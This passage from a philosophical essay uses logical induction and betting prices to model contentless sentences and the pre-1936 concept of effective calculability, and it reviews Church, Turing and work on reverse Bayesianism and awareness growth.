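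However, the market can't treat S itself as an ordinary sentence. Every world makes either S or its negation true, so if the accepted list also contained the usual rules for "true" and "false", the prices of "S is true" and "S is false" would have to add up to a dollar, leaving "S has no content" with a price of zero. This is Williamson's argument again, expressed in prices. The market could avoid this result by selling shares in claims that quote S, but not in S itself.

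Longer sentences that contain S also need a rule. Suppose the probability of rain in Paris is 0.5, whatever the status of S. Then "it is before noon on the sun and it is raining in Paris" is true with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If an empty part makes the whole sentence empty, the sentence is false with probability 0.3, and a bet refunded when the sentence is empty costs 0.1 / 0.4 = 25 cents. De Finetti instead treated "A and B" as false whenever either part is false. The sentence is then false with probability 0.6, and the bet costs 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14 cents.

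Neither rule fits our judgements about category mistakes perfectly. As Magidor explains, the first implies that "if numbers have colours, the number two is green" is as defective as "the number two is green", although it sounds much better. The second implies that "the number two is green and Lisbon is the capital of France" is just false, although many people would find it odd.

### Who decides whether there is content?

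De Finetti insisted that people must agree in advance what would prove a bet right or wrong. In *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, Flaminio, Godo and Hosni consider bets that nobody can ever settle. In their example, someone can learn an electron's position or its energy, but not both. A bet that the electron has a particular position and a particular energy can never win, because nobody will ever confirm both. Without a refund, anyone who pays for the bet is sure to lose money, so the only safe price is zero, even if each part would be a reasonable bet on its own.

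Someone has to judge whether S has content, unlike whether Mary was in Paris, which anyone can find out. Proving more theorems about arithmetic won't settle it. If nobody ever added a ruling to the accepted list, the price of "S has no content" could stay at 60 cents in one inductor and 10 cents in another, just as their prices for the continuum hypothesis can differ.

Ruling on whether a sentence has content also requires a theory of what content is. Rudolf Carnap thought that a statement has meaning only if there is a way to verify it, so he concluded that statements about "the Absolute" and all statements about value are meaningless. Under Carnap's rule, a share in "'cruelty is wrong' has no content" would pay a dollar. Most people would dispute that payment, and philosophers have largely abandoned Carnap's theory of meaning. Cappelen argues that we can define nonsense as lacking content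 without accepting that theory, but this definition doesn't give the market a rule for settling its bets.

"Has content" may be unclear too. Cappelen distinguishes a sentence that lacks content, a speaker who fails to assert anything, and a person who fails to have a thought. Carnap treated these failures as if they always occurred together, but they don't have to. According to some theories, the words of a sentence provide only part of its content, and the context provides the rest. If so, a space crew that had agreed to use Greenwich time everywhere could assert something true by saying S, even if the words alone don't have a complete content. Someone could add a share in "the claim that S has content is itself unclear", but they would then need a rule for settling it.

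### Someone who has not noticed

The shares about content represent a person who suspects that S is empty, but many confused people have no such suspicion. Cappelen says they have an "illusion of thought", a phrase from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A person under this illusion believes they are thinking something when there is no content to think. Carnap thought metaphysicians had written whole books under this illusion, and that readers who believed they understood the books shared it. Some philosophers deny that such illusions are possible. Cappelen thinks only empirical work can show how common they are, and that much of contemporary philosophy is probably nonsense.

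Someone under this illusion might have a credence of 0.5 that S is true, 0.5 that it is false, and 0 that it has no content. The same credences would be reasonable for a person without a watch who wondered whether it was before noon in London, so they are a sign of confusion only if the sentence has no content. An inductor could represent the illusion as misplaced confidence that S has content, much as it can represent a Newtonian's confidence that there is only one quantity called mass. Experiments could show the Newtonian that there were two quantities, but the inductor would become certain that S has no content only after someone else had worked this out and added it to the accepted list.

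## Effective calculability before 1936: a concept not yet made precise

The phrase "effective procedure" clearly had content before 1936, unlike "it is five o'clock on the sun", but it had no exact definition. Mathematicians used it for recipes, such as long multiplication, that anyone can follow with pencil and paper and no ingenuity. They could usually agree that a particular recipe qualified, but the lack of a definition became a problem when they wanted to show that no recipe for a task exists.

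### Why a negative answer had to wait

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. For example, "every x is either F or not F" is valid, but "some x is F" is not. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann compared such a method to the philosophers' stone. The procedure would have been useful far beyond logic, because a statement follows from a finite list of axioms exactly when a single long formula is valid.

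The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* describes how logicians found procedures for parts of the problem. If a formula only combines whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not", one can try every way of making those sentences true or false. Nobody needed a definition of "procedure" to accept this method. The claim that no general procedure exists, by contrast, covers every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. In 1927 John von Neumann suspected that no general method existed, but had "no clue whatsoever" how to prove it.

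The informal concept was still definite enough to rule out one candidate definition. The primitive recursive functions are built from simple operations, such as adding one, by defining the value for n + 1 in terms of the value for n. Repeating "add one" gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, and so on. Logicians had studied these functions since 1923 and could hope that no other functions were calculable. But in 1928 Ackermann described a function that grows too fast to be primitive recursive, although anyone with enough time and paper could calculate it.

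### Church's definition and Turing's argument

In the mid-1930s, Alonzo Church proposed a wider definition, that the calculable functions are exactly the λ-definable ones. A function is λ-definable if one can obtain its values by repeated substitution in a simple notation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts, Gödel found the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel had a candidate too, the general recursive functions. In modern terms, these extend the primitive recursive functions by allowing an open-ended search for the first number that meets a condition. But Gödel wasn't convinced that they covered every possible kind of recursion, and suggested looking for axioms that state the generally accepted properties of calculability.

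Church and Stephen Kleene then proved that the λ-definable functions and the general recursive functions are the same. In 1936 Church published the identification of effective calculability with general recursiveness as a definition. Emil Post objected that it was a hypothesis, and that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

Church also gave an argument for it. Suppose we calculate a function f by proving equations such as f(5) = 12 in a formal system. If every step of such a proof is recursive, then f is recursive too. Wilfried Sieg calls the assumption that the steps are recursive the "stumbling block", because Church gave no compelling reason for it. Robin Gandy pointed out that mathematicians might one day find a new kind of proof whose steps are not recursive. Church knew of this possibility but thought it remote. He told the logician Józef Pepis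 in a letter that a calculable function that was not recursive would require "an utterly new principle of logic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* reproduces the letter.

Alan Turing started instead from what a person does when calculating. In 1936 a "computer" was someone who did calculations for a living, and Turing made several assumptions about this person:

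- The person can recognise only finitely many symbols and see only a limited number of squares of paper at once.
- To look at new squares, the person can shift attention only a limited distance at a time.
- The symbols in view and the person's state of mind determine the next step, and only finitely many states of mind matter.
- Each elementary step changes at most one symbol.

If these claims are right, a finite table can describe everything the person does. A Turing machine follows such a table while moving along a paper tape one square at a time. For example, a machine can add one to a number by starting at the last digit. At each square, it changes a 9 to 0 and moves left, raises any other digit by one and stops, or writes 1 on a blank square and stops. In response to doubts that a table can capture a state of mind, Turing argued that written notes could replace states of mind, because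 the person could always write a note saying how to carry out the next step and write the next note.

An exact definition made it possible to prove that no machine can do certain things. In a modern version of the argument, suppose that a machine H can determine, for every machine, whether it eventually stops when given its own description. We could then build a machine D that, given a machine's description, runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "doesn't stop". Given its own description, D would stop exactly when it does not stop, so H cannot exist. For any machine and input, we can write a formula of logic that is valid exactly when the machine stops on that input. A machine that decided validity could therefore be used to build H, so no such machine exists either.

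Church had published the same negative answer a few months earlier, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. Gödel accepted the identification of effective calculability with these functions only after seeing Turing's analysis, which he later described as correct beyond any doubt. Church's definition fitted the known examples, but Turing gave a reason why there could be no exceptions. Church himself wrote that Turing's version had the advantage of making the identification "evident immediately".

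### What an inductor could have known in 1928

This episode is the best defence of logical induction as a model of conceptual progress. With code numbers for symbols and tables, arithmetic can describe a machine and every step it takes, so "machine 17 stops on input 5" is a claim about numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues require a language that can express such claims. If someone had started an inductor for Peano arithmetic in 1928, it would have priced the sentence "no Turing machine decides which formulas of first-order logic are provable" years before anyone had the idea of a Turing machine. The sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, so its price would have approached a dollar.

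Human logicians can miss such results for a long time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem was already enough to show that the problem had no solution, but more than three decades passed before Martin Davis pointed this out.

However, nobody reading the inductor's prices in 1928 could have recognised the answer. The inductor had the mathematics but, as with "infinity", it lacked a link between the formula and the word people were using, in this case "procedure".

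### Adding the word "calculable"

We can try to model the link by adding a new predicate, "calculable", to the inductor's language. The following model is not in the literature on logical induction or on Church's thesis. Since the predicate applies to functions, it is easiest to use the language of set theory, which covers functions as well as numbers. The accepted list would contain the usual axioms and some facts about calculability that people agreed on:

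- Addition, multiplication and Ackermann's function are calculable.
- Applying one calculable function to the result of another gives a calculable function.
- There are no more calculable functions than whole numbers, because each one needs a finite list of instructions.

Before Ackermann's example is added to the list, at least three hypotheses fit. The narrow hypothesis is that the calculable functions are the primitive recursive ones. The recursive hypothesis is that they are the general recursive ones, which are also the ones Turing machines can compute. The wide hypothesis is that they are all the functions a formula of arithmetic can define. Suppose the prices of these hypotheses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with 0.1 left for everything else. Ackermann's function refutes the narrow hypothesis. If the other prices keep their proportions, the price of the recursive hypothesis rises to 0.6 and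 that of the wide one to 0.2.

A preference for simple hypotheses could further favor the hypothesis that the calculable functions are the recursive functions. A rival hypothesis might add one exotic function and everything we can build from it. This also fits the examples, but it takes longer to state. If the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in its description, a hypothesis that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the probability. An inductor that assigned probabilities this way would put most of its probability on a few short definitions, and the recursive functions have a short definition. The Occam bounds do not guarantee this pattern, though, since they only keep the probabilities of simple sentences away from 0 and 1.

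The wide hypothesis is a more serious rival because it is short too. It also gives the opposite answer to Hilbert and Ackermann's decision problem. The function that gives 1 for each valid formula and 0 for every other formula is definable in arithmetic, so it is calculable on the wide hypothesis, but no Turing machine can compute it. The agreed examples are all calculable functions, so they can't rule out a hypothesis that counts more functions as calculable. In 1928 nobody could point to a particular function and get general agreement that it was not calculable.

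Kleene's 1952 survey reported that every calculable function investigated so far had turned out to be recursive. An inductor that kept receiving such examples would come to assign high probability to the next one being recursive. But the limiting price of the general claim that all calculable functions are recursive would stay below a dollar, because the wide hypothesis is consistent with every example. As with the continuum hypothesis, bets on the claim are not settled unless the deductive process proves or disproves it.

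Many logicians were impressed that so many definitions turned out to be equivalent, including λ-definability, recursion, Turing machines, Post's systems and, later, register machines. Gandy called this the argument by confluence. An inductor would learn the equivalences as theorems, so the corresponding versions of the hypothesis would have the same limiting price. But that price might not be much higher than it would be without the equivalences. Suppose again that each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. Five equally short definitions of the same functions would then have five times the weight of one, which is the same as making one definition about 2.3 bits shorter. Logicians treated the agreement as far stronger evidence than that. Georg Kreisel thought they should be more cautious, because several equivalent definitions could all contain the same systematic error.

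The deductive process could settle the question by listing axioms about calculability, as Gödel had suggested. Sieg condensed Turing's assumptions about the human calculator into four axioms. Gandy stated four others for machines, including machines that process many symbols at once, and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them. If the deductive process listed suitable axioms, the inductor could derive that every calculable function is recursive, and the price of that claim would go to a dollar. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a proof convinces only people who already accept that the axioms describe calculability. Someone has to make that judgement before the axioms are listed.

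### Did Turing find the meaning or choose it?

Gödel thought that the concept of mechanical procedure had been sharp all along, but that people had not perceived it clearly before Turing. Ackermann's example supports this view, since people could use the informal concept to refute a definition before anyone had a better one. Post's work also supports it. He independently gave substantially the same account as Turing, describing a worker who marks and erases boxes according to fixed directions. If Turing had merely made a choice, it would be surprising for someone else to make the same one.

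Gandy regarded Turing's argument as the outline of a proof. Saul Kripke went further, arguing that mathematicians can prove that effective calculability is Turing computability. He treats a calculation as a kind of deduction from the instructions. If we can write the instructions and each step in first-order logic, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of the result, and a Turing machine can find it by searching. Someone who shares Gandy's worry about new kinds of proof might still doubt that every calculation fits into first-order logic.

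The opposing view is that the old concept was not sharp. Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" for the way a word's established use can leave possible cases undecided. Shapiro (2006), in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, applies this idea to the debate about Church's thesis. If "calculable" had open texture, Turing's definition partly decided how to use the word in cases that earlier usage had left open.

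One possible case is a method that nobody could finish. Testing a formula with 50 component sentences by trying every combination of truth values takes 2⁵⁰ rows, more than a quadrillion. This is a procedure under Turing's definition, but a practical person in 1928 might not have called it one. Computer scientists now have a separate concept of efficient computation, which logical induction uses to define its traders. But the case is weak evidence for open texture, because Hilbert and Ackermann had asked only that the number of operations be finite and had set no limit on it.

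A harder case is a search that always succeeds, although nobody can prove that it does. The search gives a calculable function on Turing's definition, but someone could reasonably have required a proof that the recipe always finishes before calling it a procedure. Usage in 1928 may not have settled the matter. Gödel later questioned one of Turing's assumptions, arguing that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of distinct states of mind might grow without limit.

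Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that the calculable functions are the recursive ones but denies that Turing explained what "calculable" means. A Turing machine handles symbols, so we need a way of matching symbols with numbers before we can say which function it computes. Suppose we wrote each number n as usual but added a star if machine n eventually stops when started on a blank tape. A machine could then "compute" which machines stop just by looking for the star. To exclude this notation, we have to require that the matching of symbols with numbers be calculable, which uses the concept we were trying to explain. On this view, a definition can pick out the right functions and still leave some of the original concept unexplained.

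As in the dispute over the continuum hypothesis, an inductor could have the same prices whether "calculable" already had a meaning that people had yet to discover or people had yet to decide what it meant.

### When the option is new

So far the inductor has had the word "calculable" and a formula for each hypothesis from the start. People sometimes have to add a hypothesis they had never considered. A logical inductor's language is fixed, so modelling this requires a different theory.

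Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such cases. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence eliminates some possibilities and the rest keep their relative probabilities. In the reverse case, a person discovers a new possibility, and the old ones keep their relative probabilities while giving up some of their total to make room. If A and B are old possibilities and P⁺ is the credence after the discovery, then

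P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose a logician in the early 1920s has thought of only two accounts of the calculable functions, and has a credence of 0.6 in the narrow one and 0.4 in the wide one. Someone then describes the general recursive functions, and the logician gives this account a credence of 0.2. The logician divides the remaining 0.8 between the old accounts in the same ratio as before, so the credence in the narrow account falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the credence in the wide one to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

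Karni and Vierø justify the rule with preferences between bets. At the original credences, a bet that pays $2 if the narrow account is right and a bet that pays $3 if the wide account is right are each worth $1.20. Neither pays anything if the new account is right, so learning about that account seems to give no reason to prefer either bet. At credences of 0.48 and 0.32, each bet is worth $0.96, so the logician is still indifferent.

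In their theory, each possibility specifies which outcome every action would lead to. Two actions and two outcomes give four possibilities, and discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine. Columbus, for instance, could consider sinking, turning back or reaching India, but could not have listed discovering a new continent.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be relevant to how old ones compare. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. If your credences were 0.8 in an affair and 0.1 in a warm friendship, the rule would keep the ratio at eight to one. But the party would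 explain the visit innocently, so a warm friendship should become more likely relative to an affair.

The idea of a Turing machine could have had a similar effect on the logician. A Turing machine can compute every primitive recursive function, but computing many of the functions definable in arithmetic would require checking infinitely many numbers. Someone who had just understood Turing's analysis might therefore lower their credence in the wide account more than in the narrow one, although neither account mentions machines.

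A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps, in which the person first adds the new option without changing the old ratios and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, since the person receives no further information after becoming aware of the option. Another defence is that the old sentences express different propositions once the person understands the new possibility, so the ratios before and after do not compare the same propositions. They find this ad hoc. It would also make the rule much less useful for studying confusion, because if "calculable" expressed a new concept after 1936, the rule would not specify how credences about the old concept should affect credences about the new one.

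Their own model explains why old and new beliefs are hard to separate. In this model, a possibility assigns true or false to each basic proposition the person is aware of. When the person becomes aware of another proposition, longer possibilities that also assign it a truth value replace all the earlier ones. Even a familiar proposition then corresponds to a different set of possibilities, so there is no clear group of credences that the discovery leaves unchanged.

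Some philosophers would instead reserve credence for "none of the above". The logician could have started with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the last for accounts nobody had thought of, and later moved some of the 0.2 to the recursive functions. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of such an option when they have no idea what it includes. Even if they can, reserving credence does not provide a description of the recursive functions, so someone still has to find one.

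Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two examples to raise a different problem. In the first, you hear singing from the shower in a flat where you think only Bob and his landlord live. Your credence is 0.5 that the landlord is singing and 0.5 that Bob is, and since Bob is the only tenant you know of, your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant. It would be natural to change your credences to 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant, which raises your credence that a tenant is singing to 0.6.

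In the second example, you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge on that side instead. This should not make tails more likely, so your credence in heads should stay at 0.5. Your credence in the lion might drop to 0.4, leaving 0.1 for Stonehenge.

The two cases have the same structure and the same starting credences. In each, two descriptions seemed equivalent until the new option separated them. If the rule covered every pair of old propositions, "Bob" and "a tenant" would have to keep equal credences, and the other tenant would get zero, so we have to choose which ratios to preserve. We should preserve the ratio of landlord to Bob in the flat case, and of heads to tails in the coin case. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can give the right answer in both.

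The same choice arises for calculability. Suppose the logician has credence 0.5 that the calculable functions are those definable by recursion and 0.5 in the wide account, but knows only primitive recursion. The logician then learns of general recursion. If we treat this like the coin, the wide account stays at 0.5, and the two kinds of recursion might get 0.3 and 0.2. If we treat it like the flat, the credences might be 0.4 for the wide account, 0.4 for primitive recursion and 0.2 for general recursion. The original credences do not determine which treatment is right.

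Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes towards many possibilities they have not consciously considered. Someone who had often stayed with Bob would be astonished to learn of another tenant, while a first-time visitor would not. These dispositions could explain how each person's credences should change. But Mahtani leaves aside radically new concepts, and Turing's analysis may have introduced one. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's examples by treating revising the possibilities and assigning credences to them as separate steps. The logician would have to work out how general recursion relates to the older accounts before deciding how much credence to give it.

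Assigning a low credence to an idea is also different from lacking the idea. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) proves that, in its model, one cannot define awareness in terms of knowledge and belief. So a record of what someone knows and believes may not show which ideas they have never had.

Even where reverse Bayesianism gives sensible results, it applies only once someone has thought of the new option. Like Garber's "T entails E", the option enters the calculation as an unanalysed sentence. Turing's idea seems to have started with a lecture he attended in Cambridge in 1935. The lecturer, Max Newman, recalled describing a constructive process as purely mechanical, perhaps even something a machine could carry out. He believed that this led Turing to ask what sort of machine it would be.

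The rule doesn't determine the weight of the new option either. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where its starting probabilities come from either. In the logician's case, weights of 0.20 and 0.99 would both satisfy the rule. When Church proposed that the general recursive functions were all the calculable ones, Gödel doubted it. He was convinced once Turing had described the same functions in terms of what a person with pencil and paper can do.
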